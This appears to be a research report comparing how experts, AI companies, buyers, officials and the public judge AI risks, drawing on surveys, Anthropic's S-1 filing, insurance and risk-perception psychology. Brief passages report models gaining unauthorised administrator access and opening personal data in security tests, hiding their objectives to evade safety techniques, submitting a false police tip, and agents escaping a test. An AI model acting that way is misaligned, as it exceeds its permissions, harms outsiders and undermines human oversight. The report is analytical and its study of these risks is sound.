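The institute compared each pair of professions on questions from the first three waves that measured how much AI progress people expected. Of 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20, so the institute concluded that the professions did not differ systematically. This goes against the common belief that economists doubt AI's progress and company staff exaggerate it.

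These questions were about how fast AI will advance and spread, so people who gave similar answers may still disagree about how dangerous it is. Only 20 of the 76 industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the result applies to the AI industry in a broad sense, and the average could easily hide a different view among staff with access to unreleased models.

The institute compared its panel's 2025 forecasts with public statements by the heads of the leading companies, who did expect much faster progress. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had predicted AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, and had said that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs to grow by 2% by 2030. Experts have since raised their estimate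 of AI's importance a little, but in spring 2026 their median date for AI that outperforms skilled professionals at nearly all desk work was still 2050, assuming it arrives this century.

This comparison is less reliable than the one between professions because the leaders were not answering the panel's questions. The institute also chose statements that had attracted attention, and a chief executive who expected slow progress would attract less.

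Karger and colleagues asked five groups the same questions about the economy: academic economists, employees of the organisations that build the most advanced models, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The results are therefore more relevant to lost jobs and inequality than to deaths. The median person in every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year, somewhat faster than official forecasts. With rapid AI progress, economists expected growth of 3.5% and a fall in the share of adults in the labour force from 62% to 55% by 2050. Experts as a whole attributed about half of that fall, or around 10 million jobs, to AI.

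Forecasts varied much more within the groups than between them, so knowing that someone is an economist or works for an AI company tells us little about what that person will predict. Karger and colleagues also found that disagreement about what very capable AI would do to the economy accounted for more of the spread in the experts' long-run forecasts than disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

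The evidence on company staff is again weak because only 27 took part. Even a yes-or-no percentage from 27 people has a margin of error of up to 19 points either way, so a moderate difference between company staff and everyone else could go undetected.

The groups differed more over which policies to support. Among economists, 71.8% supported retraining workers for an economy with AI, 37.4% supported a universal basic income and 13.7% supported a government job guarantee. The public supported all three kinds of measure.

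A person's speciality may matter more than their profession or employer. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements, on a scale from 1 to 5. Industry staff and academics leaned slightly towards agreeing that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks of advanced AI, averaging 3.57 and 3.27, while AI safety researchers averaged 1.57. Safety researchers also agreed least that we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, averaging 1.29, compared with 2.93 for academics and 2.71 for industry staff.

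On both statements, the gap between academics and industry was less than a quarter of the gap between academics and safety researchers. But the groups were very small (73 academics, 18 people from industry and 10 safety researchers), and only 10% of the people Field contacted replied. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, to which Field also belonged. The answers also can't be turned into probabilities. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 2%, but believes most people put it at zero, could strongly disagree that people overstate it.

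### Specialists in AI risk

People who work on AI's dangers give the highest estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. A team from MIT and the University of Queensland ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts included academics, government policymakers, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, and people who manage AI risk for banks and other large companies. The risk managers would count as buyers, but the study doesn't report their answers separately.

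The experts considered 24 kinds of risk over the next five years. On average, they gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if governments and companies took no new precautions. The highest figures were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, and 21% for the use of AI in weapons and cyberattacks. With practical, affordable precautions, both fell to about 12%, and none of the 24 was below 5%.

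These numbers are far above LEAP's 0.3% for a catastrophe by 2030, largely because the Delphi study defines "catastrophic" differently. More than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a worldwide collapse of democracy would each qualify. The study first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot because some AI risks already cost more than that each year. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, and LEAP's experts expected the annual figure to reach $46 billion by 2031 even with slow AI progress. A Delphi expert who added up several years of AI-assisted fraud could reach a total above $100 billion without imagining any single disaster.

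A better comparison is with LEAP's major harm event, which has the same financial threshold and which LEAP's experts gave a roughly 16% chance by 2031. The Delphi team warns against adding up the probabilities of its 18 risks, because one catastrophe could involve several of them. But the chance of at least one catastrophe can't be lower than the chance of the most likely one, so the panel's answers imply at least 21.5% by 2030. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the figure would be 85% (1 − 0.9<sup>18</sup>). The specialists therefore seem more pessimistic than LEAP's experts, although how much more depends on how much the risks overlap.

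The answer format may also have raised the experts' estimates. For each risk, every expert divided 100 points between five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Someone with no idea might put 20 points on each level, which gives catastrophe a 20% chance. The panel's highest average for catastrophe was 21.5%. That doesn't prove that the experts were guessing, but this format can easily make uncertain experts look alarmed.

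Recruitment probably skewed the results in the same direction. The team invited 826 people from its own lists and colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them took part. The other 109 participants signed up through a public form or came through the team's professional contacts. The team concedes that such volunteers may worry more than other experts. Each person also rated only the risks they specialised in, and people often specialise in what worries them. When all the experts chose their top three concerns from the full list, overreliance on AI came eighth, although the specialists had ranked it only twentieth for severity.

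AI safety leaders are an even more selective group. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering of people who work on threats to humanity's survival, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%. Nobody answered below 5%, the median answer among AI researchers in 2023.

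People who thought extinction very unlikely would have had little reason to attend or to build a career on preventing it. One participant also complained that the organisers had chosen guests partly because they shared certain views, and had given them influential essays to read before polling them. The organisers replied that many guests had probably answered before reading the essays and that the answers varied widely.

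The 25% also covers more than mass death. One respondent put extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment was a significant further risk, though not necessarily a bad outcome. LEAP's catastrophe question excludes a future in which AI takes control and nobody dies. The two groups also expect different technology. The safety leaders' median date for AI that could automate over 90% of jobs was 2033, which is close to LEAP's rapid scenario. In that scenario, LEAP's median expert gave a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100. The fairest comparison is therefore between 25% and 10%, a much smaller gap than between 25% and LEAP's 2%, though the 25% still covers a broader range of outcomes.

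### How wording and self-selection move the numbers

For several years, the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues was the usual source for what AI researchers think about extinction. It is now useful mainly as history and as a test of how much wording matters, because the team gave each respondent only one of three versions of its extinction question.

| What respondents gave a probability for | Median | Mean |
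|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing the same outcome within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

*Source: Grace and colleagues.*

The second version describes one way the first could happen, so it can't be more likely, yet its median was twice as high. Perhaps a specific route to disaster is easier to picture than "AI advances" in general. The mean rose by only about 3 points, so the doubling of the median exaggerates the effect. People who are guessing tend to choose round numbers such as 5% and 10%, and a modest shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other.

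The gap between median and mean matters more. At least half of those who answered the first version said 5% or less, but a minority gave such high figures that the average came to 16.2%. The same answers from AI researchers can therefore be accurately reported as a risk of 5% (the median) or 16% (the mean). LEAP reports medians and the Delphi study reports means, which makes the Delphi figures look higher still.

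Survey answers without numbers are even harder to compare. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 3% could reasonably call that moderate, or even high, given what is at stake. So this result doesn't show that the public considers extinction more likely than researchers do.

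A survey's questions can also affect who answers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to the 2023 survey after reading the questions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he thought many of them assumed the perspective of people who already fear extinction. The survey's high completion rate doesn't rule out that other sceptics did the same, because it excludes people who read the questions beforehand and chose not to take part.

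A survey of an audience at Harvard shows how much self-selection can affect the answers. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk there about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his co-written book on the danger of superhuman AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the talk. Before the talk, the median person chose the range from 40% to 60% for the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. That is about ten times the median in the 2023 survey of researchers, from which the question was adapted.

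The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, which probably explains much of the difference. But Kestin and Soares also changed the question. They told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and they replaced the blank space for a number with seven ranges. The lowest was "under 5%", so someone who thought the chance was one in a million had to tick the same box as someone who thought it was 4%. They labelled the middle range "roughly a coin flip", and people with no firm view may tend to choose it.

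After the talk, the median rose to the 60–80% range. Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 10 self-described experts, 2 lowered their estimates and none raised them. An hour of argument can apparently change a newcomer's estimate a lot, which is a reason to give less weight to any single probability from people new to the question.

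Researchers' views may also have changed since 2023. That year, 35% of the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed said slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% preferred faster progress. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The two surveys asked different questions and may have drawn different respondents, but we can no longer assume that the 5% from 2023 reflects what researchers believe.

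## How companies that sell AI and organisations that buy it judge its risks

Few surveys specifically sample people who sell or buy AI. Most of what we know about how these two groups judge its risks comes from their statements and, indirectly, from their contracts, insurance, published policies and spending. The statements appear in interviews, legal filings, open letters and the few surveys that reach executives and officials. Many have no consequences for the speaker. Actions have more, but they are harder to interpret because people act for many reasons. A company may buy an AI system because it thinks the system is safe, or because someone else will pay if it isn't.

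### What Anthropic tells the public and its investors

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best-documented seller because it had to publish a prospectus before offering shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, is both an advertisement for the shares and a legal warning about them.

The opening of Anthropic's SEC filing reads like marketing. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), Anthropic writes there that AI could "bring cures for major diseases within reach" and will change the economy more than industrialisation, electricity or the internet did. Anthropic makes the claim about cures conditional on people managing AI well, but doesn't estimate in that sentence how likely that is.

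Nearly a third of the document then lists what could go wrong. In the passage that drew the most attention, Anthropic writes that "concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" that advanced AI without proper safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors can learn from this passage that some people are worried, but not whether the company agrees with them, and it contains no number.

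The passage on existential risk in Anthropic's S-1 doesn't indicate how likely such a catastrophe is. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has elsewhere put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. That is at least twice the 5% median among AI researchers in 2023, perhaps partly because company leaders expect much faster progress than most experts do.

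Readers of the filing disagreed about its tone. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called the risk factors the wildest in the history of share offerings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger quite a lot. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the warnings are extreme for a company selling shares but mild given that its chief executive thinks AI has at least a one in ten chance of destroying humanity.

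### Why a prospectus lists risks without probabilities

American securities law gives companies strong reasons to list risks and almost no reason to say how likely each one is. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules require a prospectus to discuss the material factors that make an investment risky. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The US Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and its size.

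An unlikely disaster can therefore be material if it would be big enough. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company and some existing shareholders planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, for a total of $58 billion to $64 billion. A 1% chance that investors lose all of that money is an expected loss of about $600 million, so most lawyers would disclose the risk.

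The penalties also encourage companies to list many risks. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a registration statement misstates a material fact or omits one that it needed to include. Leaving out a real risk could therefore be very expensive, so companies have reason to add even doubtful ones, which take only a paragraph each. The rules don't require companies to estimate how likely each risk is, and an estimate would give investors another claim to challenge in court. Congress protects some corporate forecasts from lawsuits, but not those made in initial public offerings.

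The length of a risk section is a poor guide to how dangerous a company thinks its products are. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. By Mills's count, Anthropic's risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta. But those of the quantum-computing company Quantinuum run to 50,400, more than three times Meta's total, and Quantinuum is unlikely to be three times as dangerous.

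A risk factor also describes possible losses to investors, and an investor who pays $74 for a share can lose only $74, whether a lawsuit bankrupts the company or civilisation collapses. Anthropic's lawyers included both the risk of moving too slowly and the risk of moving too fast because either could lose investors money, and the filing doesn't rank them. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to speed up its own AI research. Mills reports a warning that the models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

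Statements about past events are more informative. American courts have found it misleading to describe a risk as hypothetical after it has come true, so companies have a reason to admit past failures. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Mills reports that in one case a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, then changed settings and opened someone's personal information. The company also conceded that people had got around its safeguards. According to Nolan, it said that its models had become better at evading some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that this may reduce its ability to measure how well they follow human intentions.

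Changes between versions of the filing are informative too. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", meaning that AI is greatly speeding up AI development. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on 2 November the company added that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On 10 November the company said in a further amendment that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Investors still had no probability of harm, but they did have the company's judgment about a defined event that has consequences under its own rules.

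### The bioweapons letter

Company heads use more direct language when they want a law passed. On 4 June 2026, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, together with Meta's chief AI officer, signed an open letter about biological weapons. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped to organise the letter, published it as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories asked Congress to require suppliers of synthetic DNA, which researchers can order online, to check each order for dangerous sequences, verify the customer and keep records.

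They wrote that AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own fields. They called the evidence about the present threat "genuinely mixed", but saw "a real possibility" that AI will significantly weaken the knowledge barriers that have kept such weapons from people who would use them. Like the prospectus, the letter contains no probability.

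The letter's many signatories included AI executives, DNA manufacturers, former defence officials and Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*. It could only contain what all of them would accept. According to the letter, support for screening doesn't depend on any particular view of AI. The letter is therefore better evidence that the signatories agree on a precaution than that they agree on the size of the danger.

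The precaution would also place little burden on AI companies, because the new duties would fall on DNA suppliers. Several suppliers signed the letter anyway, but many of the largest already screen their orders, and a law would make their competitors do the same. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), reporting on the letter for Fortune, pointed out that the AI executives were asking for protection from a threat their own technology had helped create. If they had asked Congress to require similar checks on their own models, we would have learned more about how seriously they take the danger.

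Such warnings may well be sincere, even if they also advertise how powerful the products are. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that its writers ask almost every AI leader in private which risk worries them most, and almost all describe an engineered pathogen that spreads too quickly to stop. Axios considers this plausible but not likely. The leaders were naming their worst fear, which may not be the harm they most expect.

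### What executives and officials worry about

The surveys that come closest to sampling corporate buyers are from Just Capital, an American nonprofit that assesses how well large companies meet the public's priorities. It also sells companies data comparing them with their peers, so it benefits if executives worry about public trust. In autumn 2025, Just Capital (2025) surveyed 111 corporate executives, 98 institutional investors and analysts, and more than 2,000 American adults. Some of the executives may work for companies that sell AI, but most large companies are mainly buyers.

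Just Capital (2026) repeated the survey in January and ran a third wave in April. In each wave, most people in all three groups expected AI to be a net positive for society within five years.

| Expect AI to be a net positive | Corporate leaders | Investors | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 93% | 80% | 58% |
| January 2026 | 90% | 94% | 66% |
| April 2026 | 90% | 76% | 70% |

*Source: Just Capital.*

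Just Capital's figures for the public are surprisingly high. In a Quinnipiac poll from the same spring, only 34% of Americans thought AI would do more good than harm. Just Capital asked about the next five years and offered a choice between net positive and net negative, which may explain part of the difference. Its sampling may explain more. Just Capital matches its samples to the make-up of the population, but it says one of its later online polls didn't recruit people at random, and the quarterly surveys may share that weakness. If so, the real gap between executives and the public could be much wider than the 20 points in April.

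The investors' answers also moved oddly, rising 14 points and then falling 18. If each wave included about 100 investors, as the first did, chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall. Either investors changed their minds within three months or the later wave included a different kind of investor.

Executives and the public agreed more about safety than about jobs. In the first wave, 53% of the public and 62% of investors rated AI safety and security a top concern, and corporate leaders also placed it at or near the top. But TechRadar's *Corporate leaders and investors enthusiastic about AI* reported that about half the public worried about job losses, compared with one in five corporate leaders. Executives may see fewer jobs as a saving or expect staff to move to other work.

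Just Capital found that the share of executives expecting large-scale job losses within two or three years rose from 13% to 22% between the second and third waves, though in samples of around a hundred people, that rise could be chance. The share willing to spend more than 5% of their AI investment on displaced workers also rose, from 9% in autumn 2025 to 17%. These surveys compare what each group believes, so they don't show whether executives realise that the public is less hopeful than they are.

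Government is the other large buyer. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 people between April and July 2026 for *AI and the Future of National Security*, a report by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI and has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe, funded the work.

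The respondents were senior and well informed, but not a random sample of officials. The team invited 350 people from its professional networks and participants' suggestions, and paid $150 to each person who finished. Of the 111 respondents, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, typically for about ten years, and 85% worked on AI's risks and opportunities as part of their jobs. Some no longer hold office, so they advise on government purchases rather than make them. The team accepts that it may have over-represented people who already considered AI important.

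These respondents worried most about what enemies would do with AI. Asked for the top three threats to US national security, 72% included hostile misuse, such as AI-assisted biological or cyber weapons, and 51% included automated disinformation. Security flaws in AI systems and the gradual surrender of human decisions to AI each got 39%. The question was about threats to the country, so we can learn little from it about how officials rank risks to their own department, such as a data leak or a lawsuit.

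The median respondent put the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years at 33%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. In its press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology misreported this median as the share of respondents who expected it to happen.

The survey also asked separately how large a risk was and how much risk was acceptable, which few other surveys do. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10 million people by 2050, and gave the highest chance they would accept to keep American leadership in AI. Of those who answered both questions, 61% gave an estimate at or above their limit. This includes people who gave the same figure for both, meaning they thought the risk was only just acceptable.

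40% of respondents put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or more, so about 60% put it lower. If roughly the same people answered each question, at least 21% (61% + 60% − 100%) must have put the chance below 5% and still considered it at or beyond the limit of what they would accept. Many officials who give catastrophe a low probability may therefore still think the country is taking too much risk.

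When asked what the national security community least understands about AI, respondents often complained that the community depends on sellers for information. One cited a "dependence on industry voices" and said it had no independent capacity to evaluate products. Others said that policymakers struggle to tell hype from what the technology can do, and that companies promise everything while their models fail badly in security work. Buyers may therefore underestimate risks because their information comes from sellers, or overestimate them because they no longer trust that information.

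Sellers also pay for some of the surveys of buyers. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a 2026 survey published by Darktrace, a cybersecurity company that sells AI-based defences. In it, 96% of more than 1,500 security leaders agreed that AI makes defenders faster. The survey also found that attackers are using AI to overwhelm security teams, which is worrying but also gives organisations a reason to buy Darktrace's products.

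### What contracts, insurance and purchases imply

An institution can act on a different judgment from the people who work in it. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Weeks later, the Pentagon's contract negotiations with Anthropic broke down. Nolan reports that Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a security risk. The two sides were still fighting over that designation in court in October.

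Anthropic lost a very large customer in this dispute and the Pentagon lost a supplier it had wanted, so their actions are better evidence of their positions than a speech would be. The national security respondents were closer to Anthropic than to the Pentagon. Of these respondents, 56% supported a ban on lethal autonomous action without human authorisation, and 52% supported a ban on AI in mass surveillance. The dispute may have been about who should set the limits as well as how dangerous these uses are.

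Ordinary commercial contracts are harder to interpret. Business software contracts commonly cap what the seller must pay if the product fails, often at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. Under such a cap, a customer who pays $200,000 a year and loses $5 million because of a faulty system would recover at most $200,000. This suggests that the seller doesn't want to insure its customers' businesses, but sellers used such caps long before modern AI. Unusual terms would be better evidence. Nolan reports a warning in the prospectus that the dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to demand extra contractual protection. Such demands would suggest that customers see more risk in this supplier than in others.

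Since 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have offered many of their business customers indemnities, promising to defend them and cover their losses if they face copyright claims over what the models produce. The companies presumably think they can afford these claims, or that cautious customers wouldn't sign without the promise. We can't infer from these indemnities how often the models make mistakes. A promise to pay for losses caused by wrong answers would be a much stronger sign that the companies are confident in their models' accuracy.

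Insurers have to price risk, so their behaviour might seem the best evidence. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that no single insurer, and potentially not even "the insurance industry in the aggregate", may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026.

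An insurer may refuse a risk that it thinks is small. Suppose it covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million through an AI failure. The expected cost is $10 million a year. If the failures are independent, the annual bill will almost never exceed $25 million, and the insurer can set a sensible premium. If all 1,000 use the same model and any failure hits them all at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The expected cost is still $10 million a year, but one bad year could ruin the insurer. An insurer that excludes AI from its policies may therefore fear many claims at once, or lack past data, rather than believe that AI failures are likely.

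Companies' published policies reveal even less. Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* checked 1,002 of the largest American companies for nine kinds of AI disclosure in August 2026 and found none at 498 of them. The most common was board oversight of AI, which 26% disclosed, and nearly half of those companies disclosed nothing else. Only 14% had a published policy that mentioned human oversight, and 10% had one on preventing harm, deception or manipulation. A company that discloses nothing may see little risk, or it may have careful internal rules and lawyers who worry that customers will treat a published policy as a promise.

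Spending on AI is better evidence of confidence in its benefits than of low fear of its harms. Rijo reports that more than 1,900 customers each brought Anthropic over $1 million in revenue in the year to September 2026, and that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth $895 billion, almost all for computing, or about 13 years of revenue at its latest quarterly rate. It would be unlikely to do this if it expected demand to stop growing. But the commitments are compatible with Amodei's 10–25% estimate of the chance of disaster, because a company may invest heavily despite such a risk if it expects enormous profits should things go well.

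### Harm to people outside the contract

A buyer can also estimate its own risk correctly and still ignore most of the harm. Suppose a debt-collection firm buys an AI system to match 10,000 unpaid debts a year to the people who owe them. After paying for the system, the firm saves $200,000 a year. But the system matches 200 more debts to the wrong people than the firm's staff would have. These people lose an average of $1,500 each in time, legal help and damaged credit. Four sue successfully and receive $10,000 each.

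- Firm: $200,000 − 4 × $10,000 = +$160,000
- Wrongly pursued people: 4 × $10,000 − 200 × $1,500 = −$260,000
- Both together: −$100,000

If a pollster asked the firm's manager whether the system was a serious risk, the manager could honestly say no, because the firm expects to lose $40,000 a year in lawsuits and save five times as much. The people the firm wrongly pursues would say yes, even if they agreed with the manager about every number. The manager's answer depends on how many of them sue. If 20 claims succeeded instead of 4, the savings would disappear, and the system would look risky to the manager even though it made no more mistakes.

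AI has already affected people who neither bought nor sold it. Philadelphia police say an Anthropic model submitted a false tip in a homicide investigation, ABC News reports. During Anthropic's security tests, a model also opened an outsider's information. Such harms cost a company money only if someone sues, a regulator fines it or customers leave.

A law that made the debt collector compensate all 200 people in full would add $300,000 to its costs, giving it good reason to stop using the system. Such a law works less well for very large harms, because a company can't pay more than its assets and insurance cover. If a company with $5 billion in assets and insurance caused $100 billion of damage, other people would bear the remaining $95 billion, however accurately the company had judged the probability of the damage.

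## Dread and unfamiliarity: the psychometric paradigm

The debt-collection manager and the people the firm wrongly pursues judge the same system differently because they face different harms. But people who face the same hazard also disagree about how risky it is, and in the 1970s a group of psychologists in Oregon began studying why. In their approach, the psychometric paradigm, people rate many hazards on many scales, and researchers look for the factors behind the ratings. They usually find two. Dread risk is how catastrophic and uncontrollable a hazard feels, and unknown risk is how new and unobservable it seems.

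### From nine scales to two factors

*The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein) traces the approach to a disagreement with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who in 1969 tried to work out acceptable risk from historical data. Starr concluded that, for the same benefit, people tolerate about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities such as skiing as from involuntary hazards such as food preservatives. His calculation assumes that society has already found roughly the right balance between risk and benefit. *How safe is safe enough?* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) dropped that assumption and asked people what they thought.

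They recruited 76 people from the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, and gave them a list of 30 activities and technologies that included bicycles, vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power. The participants had three tasks:

1. Some ranked the 30 items by risk of death and others by benefit to society. They gave the lowest item a 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a 200 meant 20 times as risky or as beneficial.
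2. They said whether each item's current risk was acceptable and, if it was too high, how many times safer the item would have to become.
3. They rated each item from 1 to 7 on nine characteristics.

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study and kept the wording close to the original.

| Characteristic | 1 means | 7 means | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | Voluntary | Involuntary | Unknown |
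| Timing of harm | Immediate | Delayed | Unknown |
| Known to the people exposed | Precisely | Not known | Unknown |
| Known to science | Precisely | Not known | Unknown |
| Newness | New | Old | Unknown |
| Personal control | Uncontrollable | Controllable | Dread (in later studies) |
| Scale | Kills one at a time | Kills many at once | Dread |
| Gut feeling | People have learned to live with it | People dread it | Dread |
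| Severity | Certain not to kill | Certain to kill | Dread |

*Source: Fox-Glassman and Weber.*

The researchers then averaged the ratings across participants, which left one number per hazard on each scale. Many of the scales rose and fell together. Hazards that people called voluntary, for example, also tended to be ones they called controllable and well known. Factor analysis takes advantage of this overlap by replacing the nine scales with a few weighted sums:

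score = w<sub>1</sub>z<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>z<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>9</sub>z<sub>9</sub>

Each z is a hazard's average rating on one scale, expressed as the number of standard deviations from the mean of all 30 hazards. The analyst chooses the weights (w) so that the sums keep as much of the variation between hazards as possible. Two sums were enough here, so each hazard has two scores and can be plotted on a two-dimensional map. Nuclear power scores high on both dread and unfamiliarity, and bicycles score low on both. Nerve gas and large dams are dreaded but familiar, while microwave ovens were unfamiliar but not dreaded in the early 1980s.

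A hazard's position on the map predicts how people react to it. Slovic and colleagues found that the higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier laypeople thought it was, the more they wanted its risk reduced and the stricter the regulation they wanted. They also had 78 students rate how far an accident that killed one or two people would serve as a warning of worse to come. These ratings correlated more strongly with the unknown factor (0.71) than with dread (0.58), and most strongly with the two combined (0.92). These results fit the reaction to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which caused no immediate deaths but led to stricter regulation and far higher costs for the whole industry. They may also help explain the alarm over the OpenAI agents that escaped a controlled test in 2026.

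The pattern still held in 2013, when Fox-Glassman and Weber ran their version of the study online with 83 Americans. Handguns had become the item rated riskiest, followed by nuclear power, but the overall order had hardly changed since the 1970s. The same two factors appeared, though dread counted for more than in the original study.

### Experts, the public and annual deaths

The best-known result of this research is that experts judge risk differently from everyone else. In *Rating the Risks*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1979) asked League members, students, members of a business club and a group of risk experts to rate the risk of the 30 items. They then compared each group's ratings with technical estimates of annual deaths, which they found for 25 of the items.

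| Group | Correlation between risk ratings and annual deaths | Rank of nuclear power (1 = riskiest) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.92 | 20 |
| League of Women Voters | 0.62 | 1 |
| Business club | 0.56 | 8 |
| Students | 0.50 | 1 |

*Source: *Rating the Risks* and, for the ranks, Slovic and colleagues.*

Based on the squared correlations, annual deaths accounted for about 85% of the variation in the experts' risk ratings and between 25% and 38% in the other groups'. The experts rated the hazards on the nine characteristics much as the other groups did, but their risk ratings were unrelated to any of them. They apparently agreed that nuclear power was dreaded and unfamiliar but didn't count that as part of its risk.

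Paul Slovic argued that the public has a richer idea of risk than experts do, a view that became widely known through a 1987 article in *Science*. Experts judge risk by expected deaths, while other people also consider whether a hazard could kill thousands at once, whether the victims chose to face it and whether it threatens future generations. The nuclear results support this view. When Slovic and colleagues asked how many people would die in a disastrous year for nuclear power, almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths and over 25% expected at least 100,000. The researchers thought these fears might explain the whole gap between the technology's high risk ratings and its low annual death toll.

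The opposing interpretation is that the public gets the numbers wrong. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues found in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978) that people overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones. Their participants thought murder killed about as many Americans as strokes did, although strokes killed about 11 times as many. In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein blame the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Two newspapers they examined printed about three times as many articles about murders as about deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. People's estimates followed the newspapers' coverage closely, though editors may also print what readers already care about.

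Some of the errors were very large, and no broader definition of risk would make those answers right. *Lesson 2 Background Notes*, a set of teaching materials, lists a technical estimate of 150,000 American deaths a year from smoking. League members estimated 6,900 and students estimated 2,400.

Both interpretations are partly correct. People usually knew which causes of death were most and least common, but they badly underestimated the differences in frequency. Better figures would correct their view of smoking but would do less to settle the argument over nuclear power, because it was about a disaster that hadn't happened. The official study of reactor safety estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 immediate deaths and had about a 1 in 2,000,000 chance of happening in a given year. A later government review concluded that the study had understated its uncertainty.

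### What averages and small samples hide

The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued that the paradigm seems far more successful than it is because researchers average participants' ratings before analysing them. He found that the usual characteristics explain only about a fifth of the differences in perceived risk in individual ratings. Slovic and colleagues had run a similar check on 95 of their lay participants, comparing correlations between averaged ratings for different hazards with correlations between individuals' ratings of the same hazard.

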